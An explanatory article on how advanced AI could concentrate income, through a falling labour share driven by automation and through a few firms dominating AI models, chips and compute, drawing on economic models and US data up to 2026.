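# Economic concentration from advanced AI: winner-take-all markets and a collapsing labour share

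## How income divides between work and ownership, and where it stands now

Economic concentration from advanced AI is the prospect that artificial intelligence will leave more of the world's income and wealth with fewer people. This could happen in two ways. Machines could take over paid work that people now do, so that the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Or the AI industry could settle into a few firms that face little competition and keep the profits. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasize instead the political and technological choices that, in their view, determine who gains from new machines.

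The claim about labour is about how income divides between people who work and people who own, while the claim about market power is about which owners collect the profits and how much they can charge everybody else. People often make the two claims together, perhaps because shareholders end up rich in both.

The labour share is the part of national or business income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of productive assets as profit, interest or rent. Economic rent, which is different from the rent paid on a flat, is income above what was needed to bring an asset or product to market. Suppose investors would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year, and it earns them 20%. The full 20% counts towards the capital share, but only 12 percentage points are economic rent. Economic rent is often a sign of weak competition, since rivals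 would otherwise build more data centres until the extra return disappeared.

Labour's share of income could collapse even in a fully competitive market. If thousands of firms made robots able to do any job and all sold at cost, nobody would have market power or earn economic rent. The robots' owners would still collect an ordinary return, and because robots would do the work, those returns would make up nearly all income.

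A market can be concentrated without adding much to income inequality. The economist Philip Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, that two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots. This adds very little to inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. An AI duopoly could also have little effect if people still did most of the work and AI remained a small part of everyone's spending.

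In a November 2026 speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, treated market concentration and a falling labour share as a single outcome. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he contrasted a future in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity and spreads the gains widely with one in which a few companies take the gains and labour's share keeps falling. Other combinations are possible. Cheap AI could still displace most workers, leaving them without wages to buy even low-priced goods. A few firms could also dominate the AI market while most people kept their jobs and pay.

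Market concentration and a falling labour share are separate claims, but the first can lead to the second. A firm with market power sets prices further above its costs, so a smaller part of each sale goes to wages. If this happens in enough industries, the labour share falls even if machines replace no workers.

Whether accumulating capital raises or lowers the capital share depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when relative prices change. The share rises if σ is above one and falls if it is below one. If capital per worker grows by 10%, the return on each unit of capital falls relative to wages by roughly 10/σ per cent. With σ at 0.5, the relative return falls by about 20%, which more than cancels the extra capital, so the owners' share shrinks. With σ at 2, it falls by only 5% and their share grows. Trammell's example of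 low substitutability is that a third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands. He cites a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. He expects advanced AI and robotics to change that.

### From shares to people

A falling labour share raises inequality only because capital is more concentrated than the ability to work. In a hypothetical economy, for example, the richest tenth might own 90% of the capital but earn 30% of the wages.

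| Part of all income (invented figures) | Labour share 60% | Labour share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth, from wages | 18% | 6% |
| Richest tenth, from capital | 36% | 72% |
| Richest tenth, total | 54% | 78% |
| Everyone else | 46% | 22% |

Each ten-point fall in labour's share of income moves six points of total income to the richest tenth, even though nobody has bought or sold an asset and no firm has gained market power. Nor has anyone necessarily become poorer, since the other nine tenths take home more than before if total income has somewhat more than doubled in the meantime.

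Market power can concentrate the ownership of capital without changing the labour share. If the labour share stays at 60% and the richest tenth's share of capital rises from 90% to 95%, because the firms they own have driven out firms owned by others, their share of all income rises from 54% to 56%. A monopoly that only shifts profits among owners has a limited effect while most income is still wages. The effect is much larger once the labour share has fallen, or if the monopoly itself reduces wages.

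Economists often summarise an income distribution with one number, the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If everyone within each group has the same income, the invented economy has a coefficient of 0.44 at the higher labour share and 0.68 at the lower.

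### Who owns capital in the United States

Trammell puts the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income coefficient would rise to match the wealth coefficient.

The mix of assets differs, though. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. Company shares stand to gain much more, and 42% of Americans held none in 2022. For public stock, Trammell estimates a coefficient above 0.9. He had no direct measurement, so he worked from the holdings of four groups. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of public stock, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. The richest tenth therefore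 owned 93%, close to the invented economy's figure of 90%.

Barr's speech, which drew on the Federal Reserve's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, suggests that stock ownership is somewhat less concentrated than Trammell's figures imply. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that households between the middle and the top tenth held 17% of publicly traded stock, nearly three times Trammell's figure for what looks like the same group. Using 17% for this group would bring Trammell's four-group calculation below 0.9. In the survey, the top tenth held nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the bottom half about 2%. The top 1% held a third, worth nearly $60 trillion.

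Ordinary savers have even less access to private companies. Trammell calculates that these companies' share of American non-financial corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. He attributes the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and publishing the details can destroy their value, so a firm may get a better price from a few large investors who can inspect it than from the public. Small savers have some indirect exposure because listed companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Savers' limited access matters particularly for the market claim because it affects who would profit if a private AI company came to dominate.

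### The American labour share

In the last quarter of 1960, American workers received 66.2% of nonfarm business income. By the first quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 53.7%, according to official data reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947.

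The US labour share probably fell further in the third quarter of 2026. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by that unit's price. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate for the quarter, which shows unit labour costs falling at an annual rate of 0.7%. Unless the prices that businesses charge fell at least as fast, the labour share declined again.

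Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This share and the 52.8% figure measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

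Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' nonfarm business series covers about 76% of it, leaving out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. Including government raises labour's share, because government makes no profit and most of the income it generates is pay. Including owner-occupied housing lowers the share, because it counts as income to the homeowner and involves hardly any labour.

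The treatment of self-employed people also affects the measured labour share. A plumber with her own business earns money partly from her work and partly from her van and tools, and no record separates the two. The bureau assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector and counts that amount as labour income. The 49.6% figure covers employees only, so it counts none of her earnings as labour income.

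How large the decline looks also depends on the series used. Trammell observes that the capital share is lower and flatter for the whole economy than for nonfarm business, where it has reached 44%. Pay can still rise while labour's share falls if total income grows quickly enough, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

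### Why it fell

Most of the decline in the labour share came too early for generative AI to have caused it. According to Reuters, the share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so on these figures generative AI could explain at most the latest fall, from somewhere in the 54–57% range to 52.8%. That is one to four percentage points of a total decline of more than thirteen since 1960.

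Barr said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital account for part of the earlier fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, EconoTimes reports. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the decline to how the statistics treat self-employed people's income. They pointed to the offshoring of labour-intensive production as an explanation for much of the rest.

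Barr named three other explanations from the research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. On technology, Karabarbounis and Neiman argued in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that cheaper equipment, especially computers, led firms to replace workers with capital, and that this explains about half of the worldwide fall. Their account requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, but most US estimates are below one, so the result is contested.

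Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that the typical firm's labour share had changed rather little, but sales had shifted towards very productive firms that spend a small part of their revenue on wages. Concentration can therefore lower the labour share without wholesale automation. Stansbury and Summers argued instead, in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), that workers in profitable firms used to capture some of the economic rent through unions and other bargaining power, and that as this power weakened, the rent moved to shareholders. On this view, business as a whole need not have become less competitive.

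It is unclear whether AI contributed to the recent drop in the labour share. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind today's profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending and to restraint in hiring after the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), however, lists early AI adoption among the possible causes of the drop. Daco still sees no floor at 50%, and thinks the share could keep falling while gains go to capital and to a limited number of firms.

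The official accounts for the second quarter of 2026 support Daco's reading, or at least are evidence against mass replacement of workers. In the business sector, labour costs per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while the price of that output rose at 7.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours worked rose slightly. Labour's share therefore fell by almost a point in one quarter because prices rose much faster than unit labour costs, during what Roytburg describes as a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. The accounts do not rule out a contribution from high profit margins at AI companies. Barr also saw relatively little displacement so far, though he noted signs that AI is replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

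AI could also lower labour's share without replacing workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in almost every other sector, especially housing construction and manufacturing. Data centres cost enormous sums but employ very few people. The same money would employ far more in a factory, an office building or even a distribution centre, so demand for labour is lower than it would otherwise have been. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth and conceivably reduce real wages, but probably not to cause mass unemployment.

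Krugman's mechanism depends on the investment boom, so it would operate even if the models turned out to be useless, and it would fade if the building stopped. It is also too recent to explain much of the long decline, and Krugman says that labour's share was falling rapidly before the boom. Evidence on the present is mixed. Roytburg cites a Chicago manager's remark, in a Federal Reserve survey of business conditions, that data centres are keeping construction and manufacturing out of recession, which suggests that the boom creates some of the work it is supposed to crowd out. But she also reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, are running at an annual pace of $450 billion, against roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Those figures support Krugman, because money spent on a foreign-made server pays few American workers.

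## The case that automation drives labour's share towards zero

Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, so adding machines should raise labour's share of income. Anyone who expects the share to collapse has to explain why AI would change this. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) offers an explanation using a model in which every market is competitive, so the result does not depend on monopoly.

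Korinek and Suh divide paid work into very small tasks and rank them by how complex they are for a machine, for instance by how much computing each one takes. Adding up a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over rough ground ranks much higher, although people find it easy. An automation threshold moves up the ranking as technology improves. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. AGI here means AI that can do every task humans can, so reaching it is full automation. Korinek and Suh regard new occupations as new combinations of old tasks, so new occupations do not extend the ranking. A prompt engineer, for example, drafts, reads, judges and revises, as people did long before chatbots.

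The tasks complement one another, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with only one cook can't serve many more meals by hiring more waiters.

### Why the wage rises and then collapses

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. While labour is scarce, firms put all their capital on the automated tasks and all their workers on the rest. Each automated task then gets k = K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets ℓ = L/(1−Φ) units of labour. Output is

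Y = A × [Φ·k^r + (1−Φ)·ℓ^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ.

A is productivity, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output is productivity times an average of the effort going into each task. When σ is below one, this average gives more weight to the tasks that get the least effort. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = A / [Φ/k + (1−Φ)/ℓ]. The wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is (Y/ℓ)² if A is also 1.

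For an economy with 4 units of capital and 1 of labour, the equation gives these results:

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.3 | 1.4 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 96% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 70% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation raises the wage by letting firms spread plentiful capital over more tasks, which increases output and makes workers more valuable. It also lowers the wage by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes each of them less valuable. When machines can do 30% of tasks, an automated task gets about nine times as much input as a human one, so automating another task brings a large gain. Further automation narrows this gap, so the gain shrinks while the crowding continues. The wage peaks at about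 2.6, when machines can do roughly 55% of tasks, and then falls.

At 80% the amounts are equal and labour is no longer scarce. A fifth of tasks still need a person, but so many people are available for them that an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. If automation goes further, some workers do the same tasks as machines for the same return, and output and the wage don't change. Labour stops being scarce when Φ reaches K/(K+L), here four fifths, however strongly the tasks complement one another. The wage can fall abruptly. In a calculation with ten units of capital and σ at 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that it climbs until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drops by about 85%.

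If automation stops at 80% while capital grows from 4 to 9 units, labour becomes scarce again relative to capital, the wage rises to 3.24 and labour's share recovers to 36%. If automation continues until machines can do every task, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises from 0.5 to infinity. Output is then A(K+L), and the wage stays at 1 however much capital is added. The wage no longer falls, but labour's share keeps shrinking because capital income grows. That share is L/(K+L), which is 10% with 9 units of capital and 1% with 99.

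### The race with capital accumulation

Automation therefore lowers wages only when it outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh model an economy where people always have some hard tasks left, but the fraction of tasks left to them shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values they use in their simulations and a constant saving rate, wages and output grow together and labour keeps a stable share if that fraction shrinks by less than 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, the wage collapses to A and labour's share tends to zero.

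Between these speeds, wages grow for ever, but more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. Korinek and Suh write that labour's share tends to one in this range, but this looks like a slip, because their own growth rates imply that it tends to zero. Labour's share can therefore tend to zero even while wages rise and there are still some jobs that machines cannot do.

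Their four simulations start with a labour share of 66%:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, and labour's share slips a little.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Output growth settles at 18% a year.
- **Full automation in 5 years.** The wage collapse comes after about three years.
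- **An early burst.** AI quickly takes over a large part of all work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has made labour scarce again.

The starting values imply that each collapse leaves the wage nearly two thirds below its initial level. The 20-year and 5-year horizons come from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The distribution of hard tasks, which largely determines which of these outcomes occurs, is an assumption.

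### Scarce resources, reserved jobs and compute

The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a resource earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed supply reduces the return on further investment, so capital stops growing while automation continues. Automating research improves the outlook because it raises productivity (A) and with it the wage floor, so workers can grow richer while their share of income falls.

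Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. In one simulation, a planner who cares only about wage growth lets the 20-year scenario run until year 14 and then slows automation. Wages grow exponentially from then on, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what it could have been. The jobs may also not stay reserved, since it would be hard to justify keeping human judges, for example, if AI judges proved visibly fairer.

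In the third extension, AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of tasks before the chips to run it exist. The first chips earn a very high return because each one saves a worker's wage. As firms install more chips, wages fall until no workers are left doing those tasks. After that, additional chips raise wages and reduce the return on compute, until compute earns the same as other capital. High returns on compute can therefore be a temporary result of scarcity and are not in themselves evidence of monopoly, though the adjustment could take a long time.

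### Piketty's spiral

This model has a single representative household that owns everything, so it cannot show who gets the capital income. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

In the past, machines needed people to work them, so when the rich accumulated more machines, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are low, and Trammell and Patel point out that inventors have mainly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. Growth in the leading economies has also been steady. If capital had already been able to replace labour, each technical advance could have raised the growth rate permanently.

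Full automation would remove the correction. Trammell and Patel define it as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not depend on them. If everyone then saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

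Unequal saving would make the wealth gap widen for ever. Suppose two families start equally rich and both earn 20% a year, but one reinvests half its income and the other 60%. Their fortunes grow at 10% and 12%, and after a century the second family is six times as rich as the first. Unequal returns would also widen the gap, and large investors tend to earn higher returns because they can pay for better advice and get into private companies early. Today new entrepreneurs sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs and investors own those systems.

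Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with underused labour, which would give them little advantage once production no longer needed labour. Relative incomes would roughly follow the capital per person each country started with.

### Does the share have to reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may make capital easier to substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income. But he argues that this share could climb from 30% to 70% or 80% and stay there, rather than reach 100%.

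For capital's share of income to reach 100%, he argues, capital must either be a perfect substitute for labour throughout the economy or grow without limit relative to it. Unlimited growth requires the return on new capital to stay above what savers demand, however much capital already exists. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5% a year for waiting, plus compensation for depreciation. Rapid progress speeds up depreciation because new chips make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, investment has to earn more than 33% a year for ever.

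Even if capital can substitute perfectly for labour, labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing. In the worked example above, workers at full automation still earn a wage of 1 and get 20% of income when there are 4 units of capital. Perfect substitution is therefore less of a separate route than Albrecht suggests when he writes that it would make labour worthless however much capital existed. Both routes need the return on capital to stay high enough for capital to keep growing, and Trammell and Patel's argument depends on this premise. Korinek and Suh build it into their simulations, where capital working alone earns 50% a year before depreciation. That return would exceed even Albrecht's hurdle, but it is an assumption of the simulations, and nobody knows what a stock of robots that builds more robots would earn.

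Obsolescence seems a weaker obstacle than the 33% figure implies. A chip loses value when a better one comes out at the same price, but the next dollar invested then buys more computing. The machines' total capacity may therefore keep growing even though each machine quickly becomes worthless. Albrecht himself notes that progress makes capital more useful as well as shorter-lived, and he leaves open which effect is larger.

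Scarce resources are a better reason to expect capital to stop growing. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, capital stops accumulating and labour keeps a positive share. But wages fall to a lower floor than in the main model, so even if Albrecht is right about the limit, workers may be no better off. Inequality can also be extreme without labour's share falling to zero. In the previous section's invented economy, the richest tenth received 78% of all income when labour's share was 20%.

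### Goods that people want people to make

Labour might also keep a large share because people value some goods for being made by humans. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, models people who get satisfaction of 10(1−e^−K) from K units of machine-made goods and 1−e^−L from L units of human-made ones. They can live very well without human-made goods, which add at most one unit of satisfaction to the ten that machines can provide. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, while the supply of human work stays fixed, so labour's share of spending rises as machine-made goods multiply. With one unit of labour per person, that share is about 12% when there are two units of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

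Trammell still expects the share to fall towards zero, because other things besides human work will stay scarce or desirable. Beaches and minerals are limited. Armies and litigants want more than their rivals have, however much that is. People may always want to spend more on extra years of life or on philanthropy. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Many people would turn down a free ticket to a mediocre film, and they may do the same with a concert once the alternatives are good enough. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%, so those wages would have to grow a great deal to hold up labour's share.

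These arguments concern what people will want to buy and do not settle Albrecht's question about returns. In the essay's simplest model, capital reproduces itself at a fixed rate and grows without limit if that rate is high enough. Trammell answers the objection that zero is an extreme case by arguing that a labour share stuck below 5%, or one made up mostly of a few star entertainers' earnings, would have much the same consequences for inequality.

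### A ceiling on wages

Trammell and Patel have another argument against a stable labour share. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep a fixed share of it, wages must rise without limit, and it will eventually be profitable to build machines that replace people, however expensive the machines are. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar ceiling on wages from a model in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute.

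He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though some people may still work alongside it. Employers will pay those people no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. Supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but only because they cost less than the compute needed to do it. Because wages are capped while output grows in step with compute, labour's share tends to zero, even though people keep jobs in which they have a comparative advantage.

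Restrepo assumes compute grows without bound, whereas Albrecht asks whether savers would keep paying for it. The limit may also be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18. With eight billion people, capacity would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match all human brains. AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same work, in which case the crossover would come sooner.

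He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, and compute is the only capital he includes. In the worked example, the wage is also the same, at 1, when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything. It collapses only relative to the stage in between, when machines make workers more productive. Restrepo concedes that the guarantee doesn't hold if the AI-free zone needs land or other scarce inputs, because it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

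The path of wages during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, AI takes over work gradually and total wages rise, though particular groups suffer temporary losses. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while people whose work AI cannot yet do earn large premiums.

### How far the share could fall by 2030

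Results are less dramatic over a much shorter horizon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's institute, models the American economy up to the start of 2030. It too assumes competitive markets and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
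|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Capital share (40% without AI) | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |

In the extreme scenario, almost all the additional GDP goes to owners of capital. The average wage rises, but so many people are out of work that total labour income barely changes. Pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 33.6% higher. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for it moves to capital, even if the cost saving is small. The work people still do then becomes relatively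 expensive, which offsets part of labour's loss.

Even in the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of income. But the scenario ends in 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so displaced workers can still move into physical work. The model also starts from a labour share of 60%, higher than in the official nonfarm business series, so its fall of about 15 percentage points is more informative than the final level. By comparison, the official series took more than 60 years to fall 13 points.

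How readily investors add capital matters more for wages than for labour's share. In their main results, Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3% more capital when its rental price rises by 1%. If they supply only 1% more, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI, and labour's share is 41%. If they supply any amount at an unchanged return, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI, but labour's share still falls to 49%.

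## The case that a few firms will hold the AI market

The models in the previous section assume competitive markets, but *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the market for AI models will stay competitive. If it does not, a few firms could keep large economic rents whether or not machines replace most workers, and those rents would go to shareholders, who are already a narrow group. The size of the rents depends on how much AI can do. The generative AI market was only about $3 billion in 2023, but if AI could do every cognitive task, the market for models could in effect become the whole economy.

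### Why AI favours large producers

Training a model is expensive, but running it afterwards costs much less. The same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the training cost over many uses.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 to run for each unit of work. The average cost is $11 a unit if it does 1 billion units and $2 if it does 10 billion. A newcomer with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's customers would have to charge more than five times as much to break even.

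Two developers with identical models would struggle to recover their training costs. If one charges $3, the other can win every customer by charging $2.90, and each has a reason to keep undercutting until the price falls to $1, the cost of running the model. At that price, neither recovers any of the $10 billion it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in late 2024. Developers can keep investing only if their models differ, customers are slow to switch, or investors expect some rivals to give up.

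How many developers survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. If the price somehow holds at $3 and customers buy 10 billion units, the $2 margin brings in $20 billion, enough to train two models at $10 billion each. If the training cost then triples to $30 billion and the market only doubles, the margin pays for one model. If the market also triples, the margin still pays for two. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models has roughly tripled each year, and they say it is unclear whether expected profits will keep up.

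Newcomers also need compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), data and skilled staff, all of which are scarce. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while in one count 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. Engineers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so newcomers have to pay more to hire them.

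### How the market could tip

A market tips when being ahead helps a firm get further ahead, until one or a few firms hold the market. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years. Most gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits.

Some of the forces that tipped those markets are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when a user's friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people's use of ChatGPT. Data from users helps developers improve their models, though Korinek and Vipra do not think it is the main source of quality. If extra data soon adds little, firms that are behind can catch up. Habit matters in AI as well as in those markets, because people who are used to one product are reluctant to try another.

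The AI market could also tip for a reason that did not apply to the platforms. Better models help engineers write code, so the lab with the best internal model may build the next one faster than its rivals and extend its lead with each generation. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help. The market will tip this way only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its followers' and progress does not become harder too quickly.

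### When a supplier competes with its customers

A firm is vertically integrated when it controls several stages of supply, such as chips, cloud, models and applications. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, develops the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail. Integration can lower prices, because separate companies would each add a profit margin, but it can also restrict choice. In the theoretical analysis in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merged firm no longer pays a licence fee for its AI model and so invests more in adapting it, but it cannot switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt.

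A supplier may also disadvantage rivals that depend on it. Anthropic sells the coding tool Claude Code and also supplies models to competing tools such as Cursor. Suppose such a supplier gives a rival slower service, and 100 of the rival's customers leave. The supplier loses a $5 fee on each of them but earns $20 on each one who switches to its own tool, so it gains if more than 25 switch.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this trade-off into a formal model. The supplier gives rivals worse service than its own application gets if

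a × m × s × (1 − s + r) > p × n × e / q.

The left side is the gain from winning customers, where *a* is the part of an application's quality that depends on the AI service, *m* is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, *s* is that application's market share, and *r* is the share of a typical rival. The right side is the loss of fees. Each rival pays a fee *p* for service of quality *q*. The probability that it uses the supplier is *n*, and *e* measures how strongly that probability responds to quality. The supplier therefore has more reason to discriminate when its margin is high, and less when fees are high or rivals can easily leave.

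Besanson also estimates the resulting quality gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, for several companies. Google's is the largest, at about 0.27, but the paper's inputs cannot produce that number. With a at 0.8, m at 0.4 and 20 rivals, the left side is at most 0.084 whatever Google's market share, and the gap should be smaller still. The mechanism is more convincing than the ranking of firms, but it assumes a single supplier, and many software companies can send requests to several. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool.

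A supplier could gain a more lasting advantage by withholding its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at cybersecurity than the model on general sale. Such restrictions can benefit the supplier, but they can also prevent misuse, so they do not by themselves prove an attempt to weaken competitors.

Market power could make things worse for workers displaced by AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) identifies conditions for a "double harm". Under these conditions, cheap AI first cuts their real wages, and a supplier with market power then harms them again by raising its prices, which raises costs for the businesses that use AI.

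### More leaders and a new front-runner

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69% of generative AI spending, and both relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Google was second with 7%. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 OECD brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

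A market's leaders can change often even when there are few of them. If two firms swap first place every year, neither is secure, but customers still have only two leading suppliers. On the OECD's measure, AI has both high turnover and many leaders. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically hold that position for only a few months.

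Revenue is more concentrated than technical ability. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, but their combined total of about $105 billion was still roughly half of a generative AI market that the paper cites as approaching $200 billion.

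Some of Anthropic's lead comes from accounting. When customers buy its models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI has usually counted less. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI included partner sales in full, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. A similar adjustment would raise OpenAI's August figure to around $56 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

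### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Ownership of compute is concentrated and becoming more so. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five of the largest owners of cloud and data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

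The companies that train the leading models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The five frontier labs with the most compute (these three, xAI and Meta's lab) probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest went to other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

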